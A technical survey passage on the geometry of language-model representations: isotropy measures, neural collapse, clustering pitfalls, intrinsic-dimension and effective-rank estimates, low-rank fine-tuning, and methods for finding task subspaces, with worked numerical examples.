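To test the conclusion, suppose that all the points in each cluster coincide, so the silhouette is exactly 1. Two such clusters have all their variance along the line between them, so their participation ratio is 1 and their IsoScore is 0, which agrees with the conclusion. But three such clusters of equal size at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2) have a variance of ½ along each axis and uncorrelated coordinates, so their IsoScore is 1. In general, n + 1 such clusters of equal size at the corners of a regular simplex, the n-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, have both a silhouette and an IsoScore of 1.

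What limits isotropy is the number of clusters. K tight clusters have variance in at most K − 1 directions, so their participation ratio is at most K − 1. For K up to n + 1, this gives

IsoScore ≤ (K − 2) / (n − 1)

Mickus and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds when the clusters are tight and few relative to the dimension. Their sentiment experiment had two classes in 384 dimensions, where the limit is 0.

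The bound does not apply to clusters with substantial spread. For example, two round clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and centres 10 apart, have an IsoScore of 0.63, even though a linear classifier separates them almost without error. Their silhouette score is only 0.02, because two points in the same cluster are typically 44.7 apart, almost as far as the typical 45.8 between points in different clusters.

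| Clusters | Silhouette | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tight clusters | 1 | 0 |
| 50 tight clusters in 4,096 dimensions | 1 | At most 0.012 |
| n + 1 equal tight clusters at the corners of a simplex | 1 | 1 |
| 2 round, separable clusters in 1,000 dimensions | 0.02 | 0.63 |

### Neural collapse

The simplex also appears in trained networks. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported a pattern they called neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). As a classifier trains towards zero loss, the last-layer vectors of each class converge to their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equal in length and separated by equal angles, so they form a regular simplex. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists a third property, that the classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.

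Researchers track the collapse by comparing the within-class and between-class covariance matrices. For classes of equal size, the review *Neural Collapse* (2022) defines these matrices in the same way as W and B. When collapse is complete, W is zero and B has equal variance in K − 1 directions. The participation ratio is then K − 1, so a collapsed classifier reaches the upper bound on IsoScore for K tight clusters.

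This also explains the experiments of Mickus and colleagues, who treated their embeddings as free parameters. Theorists often do the same with last-layer vectors when they study neural collapse, using an "unconstrained features model". With only a few classes, the expected end state is a simplex in a few dimensions.

Next-token prediction usually doesn't meet the three conditions that *Linguistic Collapse* gives for the original pattern: at most one more class than there are dimensions, equally many examples per class, and no conflicting labels for near-identical inputs. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens as classes but usually only thousands of dimensions, some tokens are far more common than others, and the same text can continue in many ways. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and Zhu (2023) study the case with far more classes than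 dimensions. They find that the smallest margin between any class and the rest becomes as large as possible, and prove this for a simplified model under certain conditions. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) also describes collapse to shapes other than the simplex.

With more than n + 1 clusters, the bound no longer restricts IsoScore. For example, clusters at the 2n points +1 and −1 on each axis are perfectly isotropic. The presence of many clusters therefore does not by itself explain the low IsoScores of language models.

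### Long clusters and k-means

Real clusters are rarely points or balls. K-means, the usual method for finding clusters without labels, starts from K provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This lowers the average squared distance between the points and their centres, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of W. Because B and W add up to a fixed total, k-means favours the split with the most variance between clusters, whether or not the clusters are real.

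k-means can cut long, narrow clusters in half instead of separating them, because it minimises the average squared distance between points and their cluster's mean. For example, two equal, bell-shaped clusters might have variance 25 along a long axis and 0.25 along a narrow one, with centres at +1.5 and −1.5 on the narrow axis. The centres are six narrow-axis standard deviations apart, so a line midway between them misclassifies only about one point in 740. Before any split, the average squared distance from the mean is 27.5. Separating the clusters correctly lowers it by 1.5² = 2.25, but cutting across the middle of the long axis lowers it by 15.9, because the means of the resulting halves lie 5√(2/π) = 3.99 from the centre. k-means therefore makes the second cut, and its labels match the true ones no better than chance. The wrong cut lowers the average more whenever the standard deviation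 along the long axis exceeds about 1.25 times half the distance between the centres.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for the elongation by measuring each direction in units of the spread inside the clusters. The squared distance between x and y is

(x − y)ᵀ W⁻¹ (x − y)

In these units, the correct cut lowers the squared error by 9 and the wrong one by only 0.64. But computing W requires the labels that k-means is supposed to find. Whitening needs no labels, because it uses the total covariance C to rescale the cloud to variance 1 in every direction. C includes the gap between the clusters, so whitening shrinks that gap too. After whitening, the correct cut in the example lowers the error by only 0.90, which is still more than the 0.64 from the wrong cut.

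A Gaussian mixture with full covariances fits a separate centre and covariance matrix to each cluster, so it can also handle clusters that stretch in different directions. But in 4,096 dimensions, each covariance matrix has 8.4 million free parameters and has no inverse unless its cluster contains more than 4,096 points.

Whitening fails even worse on small samples. With 500 hidden states in 4,096 dimensions, whitening the directions they span normally puts every pair at the same distance, which erases the clusters. Researchers can soften this effect by adding a small constant to every variance or by reducing the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). But PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and in the example that would be the long axis, which contains no information about the clusters.

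### The shape inside clusters

A cloud can also be uneven overall but fairly even inside each cluster. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces in the hidden states of models such as BERT, and argue that isotropy exists within the clusters.

Rajaee and Pilehvar partly agree. They split hidden states into clusters with k-means, centred each cluster and computed the partition score. Using 20 clusters instead of 1 raised the score from 0.010 to 0.262 for BERT and from 0.015 to 0.603 for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. GPT-2's score also rose, but only to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that Cai and colleagues reached a different conclusion about GPT-2 because they measured isotropy by cosine similarity, which can be near 0 even for points along a line. But the partition score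 also rises when a centred cloud shrinks, and each cluster is smaller than the cloud it came from. Part of the increase for BERT and RoBERTa may therefore reflect the clusters' size rather than their shape.

Their work on the leading directions inside each cluster is more informative. They found that these directions encode verb tense, among other properties. In BERT, two occurrences of a verb in the same tense but with different meanings were 14.24 apart on average, closer than two with the same meaning in different tenses, at 14.87. After they removed each cluster's leading directions, the pairs with the same meaning were closer, at 10.32 compared with 10.50. GPT-2 and RoBERTa showed the same small reversal.

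Removing these local directions also improved agreement with human judgements of sentence similarity. On one benchmark, it raised GPT-2's score from 24.8 to 62.3, while removing the leading directions of the whole cloud raised it to 55.7. The local method's advantage was only 0.5 points for BERT and 1.3 for RoBERTa.

More isotropy does not help with every task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites many studies in which greater isotropy improved similarity judgements or retrieval. It also cites a 2023 study by Ait-Saada and Nadif, who found that greater isotropy does not necessarily improve the clustering of texts. Mickus and colleagues describe the same study more strongly, as evidence that high anisotropy yields good clusterings. They suggest that the tasks differ because ranking texts by similarity requires gradual differences,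 and clusters introduce jumps.

### Clusters by task

Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, asked whether a model's hidden states cluster by task. They trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on 50 artificial tasks, each a small table pairing input symbols with output symbols. Each task had an average of about 152 differently worded instructions, also made of artificial symbols. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the model had to use the instruction to identify the task. Wu and Varshney ran k-means on the hidden states of the input symbol and compared the resulting clusters with the true tasks.

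The match improved during training and towards higher layers, and it extended to instructions outside the training set. Similar wording cannot fully explain the match. Wu and Varshney included hard examples in which changing one word of an instruction made it a different task, and the model mostly placed these in separate clusters from the originals.

They sometimes applied t-SNE before clustering, a method that rearranges points in a few dimensions and mainly preserves which points are neighbours. It can make loose groups look compact, so the k-means results do not establish the clusters' shape in the original space. Another test avoids this problem by using the original hidden states. For each unseen example, they found the nearest training examples, and the share of these with the same task rose sharply during training.

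Wu and Varshney also tested five open language models of 6 to 13 billion parameters on 16 natural-language tasks, each with many rewordings of the instruction. The labels were only three broad categories: knowledge, linguistics and translation. At each model's best layer, the clusters matched the categories with F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower, at 0.70 to 0.87. These results are weaker evidence of clustering by task than those of the artificial experiment, because the recorded state belongs to the input word, and different categories may use different kinds of words.

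In a follow-up experiment, they first trained a smaller model to name the task from the instruction. It then learned to do the tasks faster and more accurately than a model first trained only to predict the text of the instructions. Training a model to name the task evidently helps, but it could have changed much besides the clusters.

### Language clusters that PCA discards

If the directions that separate the clusters have little variance, PCA can remove the information a researcher wants to measure. Holmström and colleagues documented such a failure when they compared four measures of how far multilingual models share representations across languages. They applied the measures to 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, using 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages.

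Two of the measures compare translations of the same sentences. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the similarities between sentences in one language match those between their translations. Average neuron correlation (ANC) correlates each coordinate's values across the two languages and averages the absolute correlations.

The other two measures use 10,000 tokens per language. For λ, the researchers:

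1. keep the principal components that cover 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two,
2. fit one full-covariance Gaussian to each language,
3. count the share of tokens that fit some other language's Gaussian better than their own.

Interlingual local overlap (ILO) does not use PCA and finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. It combines the share of a language's tokens that have at least three other languages among their neighbours with the share of other languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its tokens. High values of λ and ILO are supposed to indicate more sharing.

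The two measures give the most conflicting results for XGLM, a family of models trained on 30 languages. The last column below gives the average score on five tasks in languages other than English after further training on English examples only.

| Model | λ | ILO | Components for 98% of variance | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B (mostly English) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 3,477 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
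| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.67 |

XGLM shares as little across languages as OPT when measured by λ, yet it transfers much better. Every model with a high λ had just two components at the layer where λ peaked, whether its hidden states had 1,024 dimensions or 5,120. The procedure allows no fewer than two, so a single direction may hold nearly all the variance in some of these models.

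To locate the information about language, Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the language from the full hidden state, from the components that PCA kept, and from the directions it discarded. Probes on the full state were at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model. In the layers with high λ, probes on the kept components were about 10% accurate, which is chance for ten languages, while those on the discarded directions were 96–99% accurate. In OPT and XGLM, however, probes on the kept components were about as accurate as those on the full state.

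This is the same problem as with the two long clusters. The centres of ten languages span at most nine dimensions, and in the high-λ layers the differences between the centres lie in directions that together hold under 2% of the variance. A high λ in these layers therefore does not measure sharing. If the kept plane contains no information about language, a token's own language fits best about one time in ten, which gives a λ of about 0.9. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B score 0.90 and 0.89.

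The scores near 0 are also suspect, because the procedure evaluates each Gaussian on the same tokens it was fitted to. With bell-shaped data, 1,702 dimensions and 10,000 tokens per language, a token's squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre averages about 1,700 under its own language's Gaussian. Under a Gaussian fitted to other tokens from an identical distribution, it averages about 2,050. Ten languages with identical clouds would therefore produce a λ near 0 in 1,702 dimensions, although they can produce 0.9 in two.

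CKA hardly distinguished the models, with values from 0.58 to 0.73. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the direction that all hidden states share, but their formula subtracts the mean first, which removes this shared offset. A likelier cause is that CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance.

They then correlated each measure with the transfer scores.

| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | After controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within families |
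|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

Only ILO predicted transfer among models of the same family. Subtracting the overall mean changed its peak by at most 0.010, so the mean offset does not explain its success. The evidence is limited because the 21 models come from five families and are far from independent. Holmström and colleagues also acknowledge that ILO resembles transfer more closely than some of the other measures, because ILO and transfer both depend on how languages mix locally. They recommend reporting ILO together with the average cosine and the number of components.

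These results also don't suggest that concentrated variance harms a model. The families with the best transfer, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, are among those with only two components. But the concentration does distort the measurement, including measurements of how a model changes. When developers trained BLOOM-560M to follow instructions, its peak λ jumped from 0.21 to 0.84, probably in large part because it lost components rather than because sharing between languages increased. The number of components fell from 20 to 2, while its ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37.

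## What it means for representations to be low-dimensional

Researchers use "low-rank" and "low-dimensional" for at least four different claims about language models. Any of the four can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

| Claim | What has few dimensions | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A few directions hold most of the variance | The cloud's large eigenvalues | Count or average the eigenvalues |
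| The points lie on a curve or curved sheet | The surroundings of each point | Compare distances between neighbours |
| A few directions are enough for one task | The part of the hidden state that determines the answer | Keep only those directions and run the model |
| Fine-tuning makes a low-rank change | The difference between old and new weights | Compute the rank of that difference |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples.

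The third claim can be true whatever the shape of the cloud. Suppose a model has to answer a question with A, B, C or D. Each letter is scored using its own row of the unembedding matrix, so which letter scores highest depends only on the differences between the four rows. Three directions are therefore enough for this task at the last layer, even if the cloud spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions and those three account for almost none of its variance. The same question arises at earlier layers, where researchers search for a minimal viable subspace, the fewest directions that preserve performance on a task.

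### Counting directions of variance

The variance-threshold count is the number of principal components needed to account for a fixed share of the total variance. Holmström and colleagues set the threshold at 98%.

Effective rank avoids the threshold by using entropy. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them to get its share pᵢ of the variance. Then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ), and effective rank = e^H

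If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are 0, the effective rank and the participation ratio both equal k. If the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, the effective rank is larger, because the participation ratio squares each eigenvalue's share of the total and so gives small shares less weight.

These measures can disagree widely. For example, a cloud in 1,000 dimensions could have one eigenvalue of 10,000 and 999 eigenvalues of 1. The first component then holds 91% of the total variance of 10,999. It contributes 0.09 to the entropy and the other 999 together contribute 0.85, so the effective rank is e^0.93, or 2.5. But reaching 98% of the variance, or 10,779.02, takes 781 components, because the first supplies 10,000 and each of the others adds only 1.

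| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Components for 90% of variance | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 1.2 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 2.5 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 723 |
| Components for 98% of variance | 781 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 891 |
| Rank | 1,000 |

The two values for effective rank differ because one definition in current use takes the eigenvalues and another takes the singular values of the centred data. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, which in this example are one value of 100 and 999 values of 1. Taking square roots reduces the first component's share from 91% to 9%, which raises the effective rank from 2.5 to 723. An effective rank therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether it was computed from eigenvalues or singular values.

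### A circle of weekdays

All of these measures count straight directions, but points can also lie on a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They used sparse autoencoders, which break each hidden state into a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and grouped the vectors that point in similar directions. In one group, the days of the week appeared in calendar order around a circle.

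Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have a variance of ½ along each axis of the plane, so their participation ratio and effective rank are both 2. The circle has a linear dimension of 2, but its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, is 1, because the angle is enough.

The gap can be much wider. As t runs from 0 to 2π, the points

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 500t, sin 500t)

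trace a closed curve with intrinsic dimension 1. All 1,000 coordinates have variance ½ and are uncorrelated, so the cloud is perfectly isotropic. A bell-shaped cloud with the eigenvalues in the table above is the opposite case. It has a participation ratio of 1.2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1,000.

Engels and colleagues also argue that the circle is a single two-dimensional feature rather than two one-dimensional ones. Its coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second. No rotation removes this dependence. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use the circles for arithmetic with weekdays and months.

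Seven points are too few to establish a curve, however, and later work suggests that the space between them is empty. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth loop through the seven weekday averages in Llama-3.1-8B. Using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they then moved the weekday token's hidden state at layer 2 around this loop in equal steps. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. It changed more smoothly when they moved the state at layer 28 instead.

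They also looked for inputs that fall between two days, such as times of day. For sentences that combined 22 clock times with seven weekdays, 99.8% of the variation between the average states for different hours lay outside the weekday plane. Clock times shifted the angle within the plane by at most 6.3°, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Moving a state along the loop hardly affected the hour the model predicted. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text, the weekday states again formed seven groups. The weekdays therefore span two linear dimensions, but seven separate states have an intrinsic dimension of 0, not the 1 of a continuous loop.

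### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The most common estimator, TwoNN, uses only each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. Facco and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). If the points are evenly dense around a given point on a d-dimensional sheet, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ball of radius r₂/μ has a fraction μ^(−d) of that volume, so the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ with probability

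P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope d, and researchers fit that line to the observed ratios. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0007 in 1,000.

The estimated dimension depends on how far apart the points are. A sparse sample from a circle with slight noise in every direction looks one-dimensional. With enough points, the nearest neighbours are closer together than the width of the noise, and the estimate rises. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on random subsamples of different sizes and trusting it only at sizes where it stays level.

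In language models, the estimated dimension usually rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle and then falls. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a high-dimensional phase in five models, and models that reached it at an earlier layer predicted text better. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a similar profile in an 8-billion-parameter model, with a peak in the middle-to-deep layers that is already visible early in training.

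In the largest survey, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated the dimension of last-token vectors in 28 models answering multiple-choice and other short questions. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, in spaces of 768 to 4,096 dimensions. The rise and fall in dimension across layers was clearest in the feedforward outputs, while the residual stream changed more gradually. On some tasks, the accuracy of answers decoded from the middle layers jumped just after the peak in dimension, a link that Joshi and colleagues describe as correlational.

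Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these curves do not track intrinsic dimension. Nearly every layer in common networks is a Lipschitz map, meaning it can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor. They prove that such a map cannot raise the dimension of a set of points, yet the estimates rise. This can happen with a two-dimensional ribbon, for example. If the ribbon is much narrower than the distance between neighbouring points, it looks like a curve. Stretching it sideways makes it look like a surface, so the estimate rises even though the dimension is still two.

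This proof has a gap for language models because it requires each layer's output to be a function of the previous layer's output. That is true of all the hidden states of a text together, but not of the last token's state alone, because attention brings in information from other tokens. For example, if every prompt ends in a question mark, the last token has the same embedding in every prompt, and its hidden states can only spread out in later layers. Schulte and Rügamer also point out that texts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so the exact dimension of their hidden states is 0 at every layer. The exact dimension is therefore useless for comparing layers.

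In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates of intrinsic dimension. The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. A published intrinsic dimension of 20 is therefore better read as describing how points spread at one scale than as counting the model's coordinates. Estimators of this kind also greatly underestimate high dimensions.

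The share of variance in the first component can suggest fewer dimensions than neighbour-based estimates do for the same layers. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, found that this share peaks in the middle layers of models that generate text, where the neighbour-based estimates also tend to be highest. The two findings are compatible because a few extreme vectors can dominate the variance while hardly affecting the nearest neighbours of the other points.

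### Attention outputs and the residual stream

The parts of a layer also differ in how many directions they use. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors each from the attention outputs, feedforward outputs and residual stream of the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank, computed from singular values, was about 60% of the 4,096 available dimensions for attention outputs and around 90% for the other two. The same gap appeared in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models.

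Wang and colleagues then tested how many components the model needs. They set one type of vector to zero, restored its principal components from largest to smallest, and measured how much of the lost text-prediction performance came back. Recovering 99% of that loss took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for feedforward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The model therefore depends on almost the whole residual stream for general text, though a single task could require far less of it.

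Attention outputs are low-dimensional partly because of the matrix that combines the outputs of a layer's attention heads, the units that each gather information from other tokens. Each head can write to only a limited number of directions, and different heads' directions overlap. Wang and colleagues split the variance along each output direction into a factor from the heads and a factor from this matrix. The heads' outputs explained the directions with the most variance, but the matrix was mainly responsible for the sharp drop in variance among the directions with the least.

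The high figure for the residual stream seems to conflict with the previous section, where two components covered 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B. Much of the gap is probably due to Wang and colleagues excluding vectors whose lengths were more than five standard deviations from the mean. The two studies also measured different layers. The use of singular values cannot fully explain the difference, because if one direction of 4,096 holds 98% of the variance, the effective rank from singular values is at most 61% of the maximum.

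### Effective rank during pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed effective rank through the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They used 15,000 web texts, the last token's state at the last layer, and shares computed from eigenvalues, so their values are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. The training loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases:

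1. During warmup, while the size of the training steps was still increasing, it collapsed quickly.
2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase it grew two- to threefold. The models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
3. In the "compression-seeking" phase it fell again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase.

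The phases also appeared in intermediate layers. A small linear model reproduced all three when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes, as is the case for tokens in a language model. Without either condition, its representations only expanded and then levelled off.

Across checkpoints, accuracy on SciQ's science questions was negatively correlated with effective rank, at −0.62 to −0.89 depending on the model. These correlations have the same weakness as those of Mickus and colleagues, because they compare successive stages of the same training run. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. During later training of one 8-billion-parameter model, effective rank rose with training on example answers and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

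They also ran a more direct test, either removing the leading principal directions or keeping only those. SciQ has four options per question, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

| Model | Unchanged | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
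| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

The directions with the most variance are evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for these questions. But ten directions chosen for the task might work much better than the ten with the most variance, so this result does not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the models need the whole space.

### Isotropy cliffs

Removing the leading directions can do a lot of damage at other layers. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) measured IsoScore in five models answering multiple-choice questions. The score rose slowly from about 0.004 to a peak of about 0.012, then dropped abruptly between two neighbouring layers. In 4,096 dimensions, the starting and peak scores correspond to participation ratios of about 17 and 50.

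IsoScore dropped when clusters formed by answer letter. In Qwen3-8B, this happened between layers 23 and 24. On one dataset, the silhouette score for the correct answers rose there from 0.02 to 0.27, and the accuracy of answers decoded directly from the hidden states rose from 0.33 to 0.96. Tight clusters for four answers have variance in at most three directions, so we would expect IsoScore to fall when such clusters dominate the cloud.

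Across datasets, prompt formats and numbers of worked examples, larger drops were associated with higher accuracy (absolute rank correlation of 0.84). The correlation between accuracy and the change in estimated intrinsic dimension was only 0.03.

Coskun and colleagues also intervened on the models. They computed principal components from 4,000 questions, removed the top ten from the hidden states, and tested the models on 1,000 other questions. Removing the components at the layer just after the drop cut accuracy by up to 40%, while removing them at the three layers before it had little effect. In Qwen3-8B, however, the clusters disappeared at that layer but formed again later, and final accuracy fell only slightly.

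This shows that the removed directions matter in most of the models, but it doesn't show that the drop in isotropy matters. Once the hidden states cluster by answer, the leading components are likely to contain the answer, so removing them deletes it. A layer earlier, the leading components contain something else. To isolate the effect of isotropy, an experiment would have to even out the variance without deleting anything, for example by shrinking the leading components and checking that the answer can still be decoded.

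### Low-dimensional changes to the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method of fine-tuning, freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and r = 8, the addition has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. For an input h, the addition changes the matrix's output by B(Ah), which always lies in the r-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of B.

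The limit applies only to the change BAh, at the point where it is added. The full output is Wh + BAh, and Wh can still vary in every direction. Later layers then transform the change in ways that depend on the input, and models usually have low-rank updates in many layers. A low-rank update therefore does not confine the hidden states to a low-dimensional subspace.

Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, studied a different kind of low-dimensional change. They listed all the weights of a layer as one long vector θ, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in the ordinary way, and saved the weights at regular intervals. The principal directions of these saved vectors form the columns of a matrix V. They then started again from the original weights θ₀ and trained only the short vector z in

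θ = θ₀ + Vz

For most tasks, z had 32 entries per layer, but the embeddings and the final classifier were still fully trainable. The table gives average scores on eight language tasks.

| Training of the layers | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 82.1 | 85.4 |
| Subspace from earlier fine-tuning | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| None | 69.8 | 57.0 |

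The comparison with random subspaces shows that the choice of directions matters. But V is built from weights produced by full fine-tuning on the same task, so the transfer results are a fairer test. With seven directions taken from the other seven tasks, BERT averaged 76.5, compared with 70.8 for eight random directions.

The task can still occupy more than 32 dimensions of the hidden states, because each column of V is a complete set of changes to a layer's weight matrices, and those changes can have full rank. For example, adding c times the identity matrix to a weight matrix involves only one free parameter, c. In a model of width 4,096, this change has rank 4,096 and can alter the output in every direction.

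A trained matrix can also have a much higher rank than its task requires. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained translators that convert GPT-2 Small's intermediate hidden states into a form the unembedding matrix can decode. Each translator was the identity plus a learned correction. They scored each translator by the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the model's final ones, which is 0 for a perfect match.

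The unrestricted correction was not low-rank. Its best rank-64 approximation kept only 59% of the sum of its squared entries, and using that approximation raised the divergence at the last layer by 54%. But a correction trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the unrestricted one, with a sixth of the parameters.

Both corrections work because they only have to agree on hidden states that the model produces, and only in ways that affect the predicted words. If all states lay on the first axis of a plane, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) would map them exactly as the identity does, with rank 1 instead of 2. The two corrections agreed less closely in earlier layers. Averaged over all 12 layers, the rank-64 translators had a 10% higher divergence than the unrestricted ones, and the two versions agreed on the most likely word only 70% of the time. A rank-64 correction also does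 not mean that the hidden states have 64 dimensions, because the identity part of the translator passes on all 768.

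## Finding a subspace that tracks a task

When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, their models did no better than guessing on science questions. Finding directions that track a task takes more information than the distribution of the representations provides. Researchers usually get this information from labels, such as the task each prompt asks for, or from the model's weights. The resulting subspace is still only a candidate, because a direction can track the task without affecting the output.

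### Six formulas

The most common methods use the same few quantities. As before, C is the total covariance, W the within-cluster covariance, μ the overall mean and μₖ the mean of cluster k. Each class or task counts as a cluster, and y is the label in numerical form.

| Method | Formula | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Leading eigenvectors of C | The most variance, whatever causes it |
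| Difference of class means | μ₁ − μ₀ | The average shift from one class to the other |
| Linear discriminant | W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | The largest gap relative to the spread within classes |
| Probe weights | The w that minimises the classification error plus a penalty | The best predictions |
| Principal components of task means | Leading eigenvectors of the average of (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ | The directions in which task centres differ most |
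| Cross-covariance | Leading left singular vectors of Cov(h, y) | The directions that vary most with the label |

Work on tasks defined by examples in the prompt often uses the principal components of the task means, which are closely related to the cross-covariance. Suppose y has one entry per task, with 1 for the state's own task and 0 for the others. Column k of Cov(h, y) is then pₖ(μₖ − μ), where pₖ is the task's share of the states. The cross-covariance therefore uses the same task means but gives common tasks more weight. With equally many states per task, the two methods find the same directions, and with two tasks both reduce to the difference of means. The cross-covariance also works with numerical labels, such as the size of a sum.

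Principal component analysis uses no labels, so its top components track the task only if the task causes much of the variance. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) applied it to the hidden states of Llama 2 models on short true and false statements that differed in little else. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the first two components separated true statements from false ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features instead, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

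To compute a difference of means, researchers often build their data in pairs, such as two texts that differ only in whether they show a behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the pair shares. The average of the pair differences equals the difference of the class means, so pairing improves the data without changing the formula. Pairing doesn't cancel anything that always changes with the label, such as the word "not" in negated statements.

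### An example where the methods disagree

Suppose we have two-dimensional hidden states, half from translation prompts and half from summaries. The within-class covariance W has rows (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), and the translation mean minus the summary mean is (1, 1). Adding the between-class covariance gives a total covariance C with rows (4.25, 1.75) and (1.75, 1.25). The top eigenvector of C lies about 25° above the first axis and accounts for 92% of the variance. The mean difference lies at 45°, and the discriminant W⁻¹(1, 1), which is proportional to (−1, 5), lies at about 101°.

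Along a unit vector u, the class means are uᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(uᵀWu) standard deviations apart. The accuracies below assume that each class is normally distributed along u and that the threshold is midway between the means.

| Direction | Angle | Gap between means | Spread within a class | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | 25° | 1.33 | 2.15 | 0.62 | 62% |
| Difference of means | 45° | 1.41 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 64% |
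| Discriminant | 101° | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 70% |

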